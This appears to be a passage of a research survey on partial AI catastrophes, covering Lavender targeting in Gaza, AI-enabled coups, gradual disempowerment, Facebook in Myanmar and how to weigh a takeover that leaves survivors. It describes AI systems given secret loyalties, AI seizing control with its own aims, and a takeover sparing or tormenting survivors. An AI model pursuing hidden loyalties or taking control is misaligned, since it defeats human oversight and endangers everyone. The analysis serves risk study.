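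Ben Daniel's article also describes pressure from the prime minister to hit more targets, according to a summary in Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026). Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When the chief of staff said that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000 targets hit, about double the total for the 51-day war of 2014 and nearly three times as many per day. Anadolu is a Turkish state agency and unsympathetic to Israel, but the totals come from the army's announcement.

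The case is strong evidence that software can remove the limit staff time used to put on the size of a list of people to kill, when the software does the searching and people decide not to check its work. Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in under three working days, while spending an hour on each would take them almost two years.

The Lavender case is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon. People decided to use it, approved the names and carried out the strikes. A politician also seems to have wanted a much larger bombardment before the software made one possible. Anyone involved could have refused to take part, but the army still hit its 15,000 targets.

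### Replacing the people who might refuse

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed large numbers of soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and enough of the public to put up with the result. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotters wouldn't need their consent.

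Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government could have the army build AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would spread to every ministry and army that bought them, and to later models they helped build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group has sole access to the best systems.

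Refusals to follow orders have mattered in the past. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Robot soldiers that obeyed the plotters would have stormed the building.

But the possibility that people will refuse orders to kill has often done little to protect persecuted minorities. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men that they could opt out of shooting the Jews of the village of Józefów. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 did so at first. People seem more willing to refuse orders to kill fellow citizens in the capital than orders to kill people whom years of propaganda have taught them to despise. So replacing soldiers with machines might make coups much easier but massacres of unpopular groups only somewhat easier, because it was never very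 hard to find people to carry out such massacres.

The bigger change for a disfavoured group may come after someone seizes power. Most rulers need workers and taxpayers, so a ruler who kills a large part of the population becomes poorer. If AI did most of the work, he would lose little by killing the group. Its members also couldn't threaten to strike and would have no friends in the army. Most people who seize power don't commit genocide, and these conditions wouldn't necessarily make a ruler want to, but fewer things would stop one who wanted to.

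Anyone who took power this way would be trusting the AI completely. If it turned out to have aims of its own, the plotters would already have removed the people who could have stopped it. The partial catastrophe they planned could then become an AI takeover that kills them too.

### Aims that need living victims

Some people who misuse AI would want their victims alive, such as a ruler who wants subjects to obey him. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, covers catastrophes that people cause with very advanced AI. One large category is totalitarianism, in which AI helps a bad system of values gain absolute control over most or all of humanity.

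Martin gives several routes to such a regime. Advanced AI might give dictatorships a military and economic lead that lets them conquer the world. Dictatorships might instead spread through surveillance and very effective persuasion. Or governments might introduce heavy surveillance to stop individuals from building dangerous weapons with AI, and then never give it up. This last route would be hard to oppose at the time because the danger would be real.

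In a scenario called "Hell on Earth", radicalisation becomes so effective that ideologies that are ruthless or glorify suffering win. They change human values permanently, and the resulting system keeps causing suffering indefinitely. Because the victims must be alive to suffer, the death toll might make this outcome look mild.

Martin's first impression is that stable totalitarianism is less plausible than war, but that both could be very severe. Martin thinks a modest rise in authoritarianism is more likely than a permanent world dictatorship, and doesn't count such a rise as an existential risk, though it could still ruin a great many lives.

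A ruler who wants to dominate a people he hates, or to make unbelievers convert, needs living victims, and robots are a poor substitute. That need would continue even after robots could do all the work, when an AI would no longer need human workers. The regime could keep victims alive for as long as it lasted, and some of them might prefer to be dead.

### Does selective harm stay selective?

An attacker trying to kill one group may kill many others by mistake, as the table of recognition errors shows. The attack could also spread because of how other people and their machines respond to it.

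Such harm can come from escalation. Jones cites a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. If both sides' machines react in seconds, leaders have little time to find out whether the first attack was a mistake. We can't estimate from one wargame how often this would happen in real wars, but it shows that players can lose control of the pace even when they know it is a game.

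Retaliation matters most when the victims have powerful allies. If a swarm killed the members of one ethnic group in a country allied with a nuclear power, the ally might respond with nuclear weapons, which kill indiscriminately. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons a much more likely route to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. In Martin's scenario of a "60-Second War", a conflict that begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan does more damage than a nuclear war.

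A computer attack can spread beyond its target even if nobody retaliates. In another of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state release a highly adaptive virus against an enemy country's financial system. Because AI systems everywhere have the same weaknesses, the virus spreads around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services.

Attackers sometimes add new groups to their list of targets. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia began by killing officials and soldiers of the old government, and later tortured and killed thousands of its own members. If the list were kept in software, an attacker could add another group by changing a few settings, without having to persuade the killers that the new victims deserved it.

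Harm seems most likely to stay confined to its targets when a government attacks a weak minority inside its own borders. The victims can't hit back, the government knows who they are, and foreign powers often do nothing. In Rwanda, the UN cut its peacekeeping force during the genocide. Attacks across a border are riskier for everybody. Bystanders may therefore be safest when the victims have the least hope of rescue.

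### Rules on military AI in late 2026

No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and there won't be one soon. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member countries met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking until 2028, when a group of government experts will report back.

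The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how negotiators cut back the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. By Friday, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

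Stanciuc reports that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia, resisted binding rules, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

A narrower ban might be easier to agree on. In 2019, Russell took part in a meeting where supporters and opponents of a ban considered a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. This would rule out swarms of tiny weapons that hunt people, while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. An 1868 declaration set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams, and it still roughly holds. To prevent cheating, Russell suggests that weapons with human pilots should have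 a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that a software update couldn't make them autonomous.

A ban on manufacturing autonomous weapons would help against genocide at home as well as abuses in war, but rules about how armies may use them might help only in war. Maas and colleagues note that human rights law, which the Geneva talks don't cover, governs police use of such weapons outside a war zone.

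The United States and China have made vaguer promises. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China said in its own account that AI should stay "always under human control". Even a firm agreement in these words might allow a system like Lavender, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is involved in the decision.

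Companies can also set limits on their customers, but governments may not accept those limits. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing in October. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

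The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Davidson and his co-authors would recognise the worry, since a company that can make an army's AI refuse an order might also be able to give it a secret loyalty. But if a government removes all such influence, it also removes the AI's ability to refuse an order to attack that government's own citizens. As a compromise, the legislature could decide which orders a military AI must refuse, and outside inspectors could check that neither the company nor the president has added others.

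## Harm by neglect: people an AI-run system does not need or notice

AI could ruin a group of people even if nobody, human or machine, meant them any harm. The people who run a powerful system might be pursuing another goal and lose almost nothing when that group suffers. Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, is a real example on a smaller scale, though neglect was only part of the cause.

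### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), they killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000, over 80% of the Rohingya living there, into Bangladesh.

For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was the whole internet. Its software chose which posts each user saw first and favoured those likely to get comments and shares, because these keep users on the site longer, where they see more advertisements. Amnesty argues that this favoured hateful posts, because they get strong reactions. In 2014, after a false rape accusation on Facebook set off deadly riots in the city of Mandalay, activists promoted stickers with peaceful messages for people to put on hateful posts. One person involved said that Facebook's software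 counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so made it more visible.

Hardly anyone at Facebook could read the Burmese posts its software was promoting. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. An investigation cited by Amnesty found only five in April 2018, for 18 million users. Facebook, however, told American legislators that June that it had added dozens over the previous two years. Before 2017, activists had repeatedly warned the company, some in person at its California headquarters, that it might contribute to a genocide.

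A UN fact-finding mission later investigated the violence. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's final report that September used the weaker word "significant". In passages that Amnesty quotes, the mission called the link between hate speech and real attacks "more than circumstantial" but also asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. The mission didn't examine the ranking software, because it had no information about how it worked.

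The case against the algorithm therefore comes mainly from Amnesty, which used internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Amnesty concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Meta admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. But according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that moderated hateful posts badly. In describing itself this way, Meta admitted to poor moderation but not to a harmful ranking system.

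When Amnesty asked what Meta had done about its algorithms before 2017, the company declined to answer because of lawsuits. In one American case, two women say the algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that the women want the full appeals court to rehear the case. Meta opposes this and says the court need not revisit its reading of Section 230, the law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

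### How much was the algorithm's fault?

Nobody can measure how much Facebook's software contributed to the killings in Myanmar. Much of the leaked evidence concerns other places or later years. The clearest evidence from Myanmar dates from 2020, three years after the killings, and shows what the software could do by then. Meta found that over 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a notorious anti-Muslim monk, had come from software that lines up the next video automatically. Facebook had supposedly banned him two years earlier.

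Researchers have better evidence about radio in Rwanda. A study that Amnesty cites found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive the main propaganda station than in villages that couldn't. No similar study compares people in Myanmar who saw ranked posts with people who saw unranked ones. The Rwandan station had no ranking software, so propaganda can evidently do great damage without it. Myanmar's army had plenty of its own propaganda. According to a New York Times investigation, hundreds of military personnel ran fake accounts and celebrity pages and timed their posts for the largest audience.

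The persecution was also much older than Facebook. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes decades in which the state made most Rohingya stateless and restricted their travel, marriages and number of children. In 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online, organised violence killed at least 192 people after months of hateful publications, rallies and boycotts. The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya in 2017 even without Facebook. The ranking software probably spread the hatred further and made the attack more popular, which may have made it easier to carry out.

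The case shows how software can optimize for one measurable goal, in a language its owner barely monitors, while other people suffer the consequences. It would have taken Meta very little money to reduce the danger or to make amends. Rohingya refugee groups later asked the company to fund a $1 million education project, less than fifteen minutes of its 2021 profits, and it refused.

Facebook's role in the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya is a poor example of harm that nobody intends, because generals planned the attack and soldiers carried it out. The Gambia's genocide case at the International Court of Justice is against Myanmar, not Meta. The court was due to give judgement on 19 November 2026, according to Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026). Facebook's software also had no power over anyone's food, wages or medicine, whereas an AI-run economy would.

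### What happens when people stop being needed

Meta could overlook the Rohingya because it didn't depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could let most people's own employers and governments overlook them for the same reason.

Their argument begins with why institutions look after people. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious one is that institutions can't function without them. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to build schools and avoid provoking revolts.

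AI could remove this dependence through a series of decisions that each seem sensible. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. As wages shrink, workers also become less valuable as customers, and governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies' profits. Letting citizens become sick or uneducated then does little damage to the budget. All of this could happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does exactly what its owner asked.

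Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy can shape governments and public opinion just as easily as they can correct it. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and on swaying the public, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the friendlier laws that resulted would make them richer still. If the state taxed those profits and gave everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem but make a political one more dangerous, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

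The process could end in either of two ways. People might live better than they do today but control a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because machines outbid them for land and energy. They might be unable to afford food even if entertainment were almost free. Rising wages would not prove that people were safe, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

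Oil states offer a partial test of whether governments neglect people they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their people, though they can use the money to keep important groups loyal. But Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and secure jobs, and treat the migrants who do most of the work far less generously. If being needed mattered most, the migrants would be treated better than the citizens. Belonging to the right group seems to matter at least as much. An AI-rich state might likewise provide generously for its own citizens and give everyone else nothing.

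### Who would lose protection first

Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity as a whole, but people would not all lose their protection together.

People who live on wages would be in more danger than people who own assets. Suppose the economy doubles in size while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. For every $100 the economy used to produce, it now produces $200. Workers' income falls from $60 to $20, while owners' income rises from $40 to $180. An office worker with a large pension fund might end up richer, but a cleaner with no savings would, on average, lose two-thirds of her income.

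Her government could make up the loss if it could tax the profits, but many governments couldn't. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that most advanced models come from a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, while many developing countries rely heavily on demand for their people's labour. Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing. Garment robots are still slow, but if foreign factories could one day sew shirts more cheaply without people, Bangladesh would lose both wages and tax revenue, while the profits would go to shareholders and governments abroad.

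Refugees, stateless people and undocumented migrants often can't claim support from any government. Governments of countries at war may be unable to deliver it to their people. The Rohingya in the Bangladeshi camps have no savings, no citizenship and little legal work, so they already live largely on what foreign donors choose to give.

Some people could also lose out because the system has no data on them. In 2020, Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. Researchers found that this missed fewer poor people than the main alternatives available to the government at the time, but it couldn't identify anyone without a phone. Software can therefore reduce neglect overall and still leave out the same people every time, whereas a clerk who makes mistakes at random will probably reach them eventually.

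### Would voters stop it?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak argues that a permanent underclass couldn't last in a democracy. In America, he says, free-market purists are rare in both main parties, and dislike of AI is one of the few things that unites their voters. He thinks that if AI hurt most American voters, the government would have to help them, and the growth from AI would pay for it.

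This is a good answer for American citizens over the next decade or two. Pensioners do little paid work, and governments look after them partly because they vote. But most people aren't in that position. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimates that about seven in ten people live under autocracies. The profits from AI might also be in California, where a garment worker in Dhaka has no vote. Voters in rich democracies do much less for foreigners than for one another, and their governments give well under 1% of national income in aid.

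Elections protect majorities better than minorities. If AI ruined 60% of voters, they could change the government. But if the harm fell on only 4%, in a few remote towns or one unpopular trade, other voters might never hear much about it.

Barak accepts that his argument depends on democracy surviving, and he takes seriously the danger that it won't. People have been able to back up their votes with strikes and the threat of revolt. AI could weaken both, and nobody knows how well elections work without them. Norway gives some reason for hope, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has saved much of the oil money in a public fund. A country that agrees how to share AI profits while its workers still have bargaining power is more likely to keep sharing them afterwards.

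### Several moderate harms at once

People could die of neglect long before AI replaced all workers. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which several harms from AI, none of them catastrophic alone, combine into something much worse. He assumes that power stays divided among many governments and companies, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Even so, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment might all increase at about the same time. His central claim is that they would interact, so that for two harms A and B

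harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone

This happens when one problem weakens people's ability to deal with the others. Bales gives four mechanisms:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens governments.
- Constant emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Rich people can buy protection, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to.
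- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong and what to do.

A made-up example shows why poorer institutions would fail first. Three hospitals have 100 beds each but differ in how full they usually are. A cyberattack closes ten beds in each hospital, and a disease outbreak brings each ten extra patients.

| Patients on a normal day | Without a bed after the attack alone | Without a bed after the outbreak alone | Without a bed after both |
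|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The hospital with plenty of room copes with both problems at once. The one with 85 patients survives either problem but not both. The crowded one fails at the first problem, and the two together leave more people without beds than the combined total from each problem alone. An underfunded public hospital is likely to be the crowded one. Bales observes that its closure matters less to people who can afford a private hospital.

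Poorer hospitals are also easier to attack. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install updates and watch their networks. The WannaCry computer worm, which spread around the world in 2017, cost Britain's health service £92 million by the figure Bales cites, though it wasn't aimed at hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many health service organisations hadn't installed it.

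Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because even a small charity could have AI agents guarding its network day and night. But he warns that attackers may adopt it earlier. A hospital in Lagos could therefore be safer in 2040 than it is today but suffer badly from attacks in the years before then.

Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, mostly setting aside AI's benefits, and acknowledges that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent worse ones. So his model can be used to explain how moderate harms could become catastrophic, but not to estimate how likely that is.

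### Poverty and exposure

Research on other global risks suggests that poor people usually suffer more than others from the same shock. Natalie Jones's chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) draws on work that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the rising water, exposure is who lives beside it, and vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them.

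Her main example is climate change. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of humanity produced 52% of carbon emissions and the poorest half produced 7%, but poor countries tend to be more vulnerable to the effects. By 2018, developing countries were spending an average of over 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, and a few up to 70%, which left less for emergencies. Rich countries have similar divisions. During the California wildfires of 2018 to 2020, private firefighters protected the homes of wealthy people, while the public crews included prison inmates.

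Attempts to solve a problem can also hurt the poor. When governments encouraged ethanol as a cleaner fuel, farmers sold food crops to be made into fuel, and higher food prices caused hardship in poorer communities. This happened because drivers had more money to spend on maize than those communities did, not because anyone wanted people there to go hungry. Critch and Tsimerman's story of machines taking over farmland is an extreme version of the same process.

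Natalie Jones leaves AI for further research, and the pattern might not fully apply to it. Poor people are more vulnerable to most failures but less exposed to some of them. If AI-driven attacks shut down electronic payments, shops in Stockholm would have to close. Villagers in Malawi who use cash and grow their own maize might not notice for weeks, but they would eventually, because their fertiliser and medicine come through the same ports and banks as everyone else's. A digital collapse might well hit rich cities first, and they might well recover first too.

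### When inequality becomes catastrophe

Inequality becomes a catastrophe when people lose what they need to live and can't get it back. A wider gap between rich and poor isn't enough by itself. If AI made the richest people a hundred times richer and the poorest twice as rich, the gap would be enormous, but nobody would be ruined.

It wouldn't take much to harm people who are barely getting by. If food prices double, a family that spends 10% of its income on food can cope by spending 20%. A family that spends 60% would need 120%, so it goes hungry. The World Bank counts about 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, and most of them are much closer to the second family than the first.

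The Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to three million people died, shows that a government doesn't have to want people dead for its neglect to kill them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that there was no exceptional shortage of food, and that wartime spending had pushed the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers earned. Some historians think the shortage was real. Either way, the colonial government arranged cheap food for industrial workers in Calcutta, whose labour it needed for the war, while people from the countryside starved in the city's streets.

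People whom AI merely fails to help are harder to classify. Nearly five million children under five die each year, many from causes that are cheap to prevent. Suppose AI finds cures that only rich people can afford, and children keep dying at the same rate. That would be a terrible waste, but AI wouldn't have made the children worse off. It would be an AI catastrophe only if more children died than would have died without AI. Nobody could measure the additional deaths exactly, and they would be recorded as deaths from malaria or malnutrition.

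### Would it stay partial?

If people still controlled the AI systems, the planet would probably stay habitable. The owners need breathable air and a tolerable climate as much as anyone, and they can't easily have these without everybody else having them too. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep the planet habitable. People whom the AI economy didn't need could also go on trading with each other. A million farmers in Malawi, for example, could still grow maize and sell it to their neighbours, and they would be poor but no poorer than before.

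That works only while they keep their land. A farmer with a secure title could refuse to sell, or sell and live on the money. Tenants, herders and families whose claims no court will enforce could lose everything as soon as someone found a more profitable use for the land.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to go further, ending in global and permanent disempowerment that they think could plausibly lead to extinction. The pressure that removes workers would also act on owners. A shareholder who insists on understanding her AI's decisions would earn less than one who lets it run, so cautious owners would gradually lose ground. Eventually owners might have legal claims to an economy they couldn't direct, and the value of those claims would depend on enforcement by courts and police, which AI might also run.

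This is the least certain part of the argument. Losing control of an economy kills people only if the economy also takes what they live on, and the owners would have the motive and the means to stop that before it affected them. But if Bales is right that wealth keeps powerful people from noticing harm, the owners might not try until a great many poorer people had died.

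## What difference it makes whether some people survive

At the end of a 1984 book, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes. The reference page *Derek Parfit* lists them as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was bigger.

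His reason was that if a war killed 99% of people, the survivors could have children and rebuild, and human history might continue for far longer than it has lasted so far. A war that killed everyone would end that possibility. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote an estimate by Nick Bostrom, which he calls conservative, of at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

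Other people think that the deaths of those now alive matter most. If so, the first gap is 99 times as large as the second. They might add that people who are never born can't miss anything. Parfit (2017) rejects the principle that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. By that principle, we could all choose to have no children, and so end human history, without doing anything wrong. He thinks this is deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. His example counts strongly against the principle, but it doesn't show how to weigh the future against billions of deaths. Someone could think that ending history by having no children would be a terrible loss, but much less bad than killing eight billion people.

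The disagreement comes down to one number. Let F be the value of humanity's future, on a scale where the lives of everyone now alive add up to 1. Parfit's second gap is bigger if

0.01 + F > 0.99

so F has to be more than 0.98. You don't need to believe in 10¹⁶ future lives to agree with him. It's enough to think that the whole human future matters about as much as the people alive today.

### How people judge the two gaps

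Schubert and his co-authors tested Parfit's guess about public opinion on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace sounds pleasant in itself, and didn't say what the catastrophe was. They also had the smaller catastrophe kill 80% of people instead of 99%, to make recovery more plausible. With this change, F needs to reach only 0.6 instead of 0.98, which should have made it easier to agree with Parfit.

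Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which gap was bigger. In some groups' version of the question, the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Another group got a reminder to think about the long term. The last group read that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was bigger.

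| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people think the first gap is bigger. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate suffering and forget about the long term. In support of this, a reminder of a couple of sentences roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit that the second gap is bigger. Most people still thought the first gap was bigger in the sterility version, which is close to Parfit's childless end of history. In the American sample, the result for that version didn't differ significantly from the result for the plain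 version.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. But the version that large majorities agreed with described a future close to paradise, which people may not expect. In a separate American sample, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. The second question also excluded anyone who ranked the outcomes unusually, including people who might prefer extinction to a ruined world. This removed about a third of the students who got the plain version.

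People mention the future much more when researchers ask them directly why extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations, and the pain of the people dying. About 69% of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within the next century would be bad. But Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth among eight problems for society to work on, behind law and order and ahead of transport. People evidently care about the future, but they give it far less weight than Parfit did.

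### Survivors who never recover

Schubert and his co-authors reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Recovery is at least possible after a nuclear war, because the war ends and nobody is stopping the survivors from rebuilding. After a successful AI takeover, the AI would still be there and could stop them. Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that the future would probably be much less good even if people survived a takeover.

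This changes Parfit's comparison. Let r be the share of the future's value that the survivors keep. If 99% of people die, the two gaps are

no disaster to 99% dead: 0.99 + (1 − r)F

99% dead to everyone dead: 0.01 + rF

Here r is the share of the future's value that remains if some people survive. If r is 1, the survivors recover completely and Parfit's argument works as before. If r is less than a half, the gap between no disaster and a takeover with survivors is bigger than the gap between that takeover and extinction. This holds however valuable the future is, because most of that value is lost even though some people survive. Someone who fully shares Parfit's concern for the future should therefore think a takeover with survivors is much closer to extinction than to no disaster.

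Survival could still have value. If the survivors have a 1% chance of one day regaining control, and with it a future of 10¹⁶ lives, that chance is worth 10¹⁴ lives on average, about 12,000 times the number of people now alive. The eventual fall of every past empire may not be strong evidence that an AI's rule would end too, because an AI doesn't age, can copy itself and could watch everyone.

The two ways of judging disasters can now disagree about their order as well as the gaps between them.

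| Outcome | People now alive | Humanity's future |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover without violence | No one dies | Mostly lost |
| Failed takeover, survivors win | A third die | Mostly kept |
| Successful takeover after a war | Half die | Mostly lost |
| Nuclear war, survivors rebuild | 99% die | Mostly kept |
| Extinction | Everyone dies | Lost |

If only present deaths count, the table lists the outcomes from best to worst, and a peaceful surrender to the AI is better than a victory over it that kills many people. If the future counts for much more, the victory is better than surrender, and so is the nuclear war. Hardly anyone would be comfortable saying that it's better for 99% of people to die than for everyone to live in comfort without power. Most of us probably care about both present lives and the future, and have never had to decide how much weight to give each.

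### Lives worse than death

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) observes that this greatly oversimplified the issue, because no policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. No AI policy offers a stark choice between captivity and extinction either. But a government threatened by an AI might have to decide how many lives to risk to prevent the AI from taking control, and the decision would depend partly on what life under the AI would be like.

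Some lives may be so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two imaginary hells. In the first, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years, and all of them would kill themselves if they could. In the second, ten million innocent people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. Each person in the second hell suffers slightly less, but the total suffering is nearly a million times greater. Parfit argues that the badness of suffering has no upper limit, so adding one more person in agony is always equally bad, however many others are already suffering.

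If an AI kept survivors in conditions like these, more survivors would make the catastrophe worse. Greenblatt mentions that this could happen if an AI threatened to hurt people to get something from someone who cares about them, such as another AI or aliens. A cruel human ruler may be more likely than an AI to keep people in such conditions.

Most published scenarios with survivors are much milder. Some of the people in Clymer's domes enjoy themselves. Many people have found their lives worth living under occupation, in prison and even in slavery, so we shouldn't assume that disempowered people would rather be dead. The survivors would be the best judges, as long as the AI hadn't altered their minds.

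### Who bears the harm

Suppose one disaster kills a tenth of humanity, 820 million people, at random, and another kills the same number by wiping out nearly everyone in a few dozen poor countries that had no part in building AI. Humanity recovers in both cases, but many people would still think the second disaster was worse.

One reason concentrated deaths would be worse than random ones is that they would destroy whole peoples. Parfit's second gap, between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying, also applies to a single people. If 99% of a people of 40,000 die, the 400 survivors might keep their language and customs going, but if all of them die, nobody will. Someone who counts only individual lives could answer that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, and that random deaths would leave far more families grieving. That's true, but it doesn't address the poor countries'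 other complaint, that other people took the risk and expected to keep the benefits.

Averages can hide this kind of unfairness completely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy when

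(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In this simple model everyone runs the same risk for the same reward. Bostrom compares it to a patient with severe heart disease choosing risky surgery. But the formula gives the same average, 42 years, if 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% are certain to live for 1,400 years. Unlike the patient, the 3% would be gambling with everyone else's lives. Even when the risk is equal, whoever builds superintelligence imposes it on eight billion people, most of whom haven't agreed to it.

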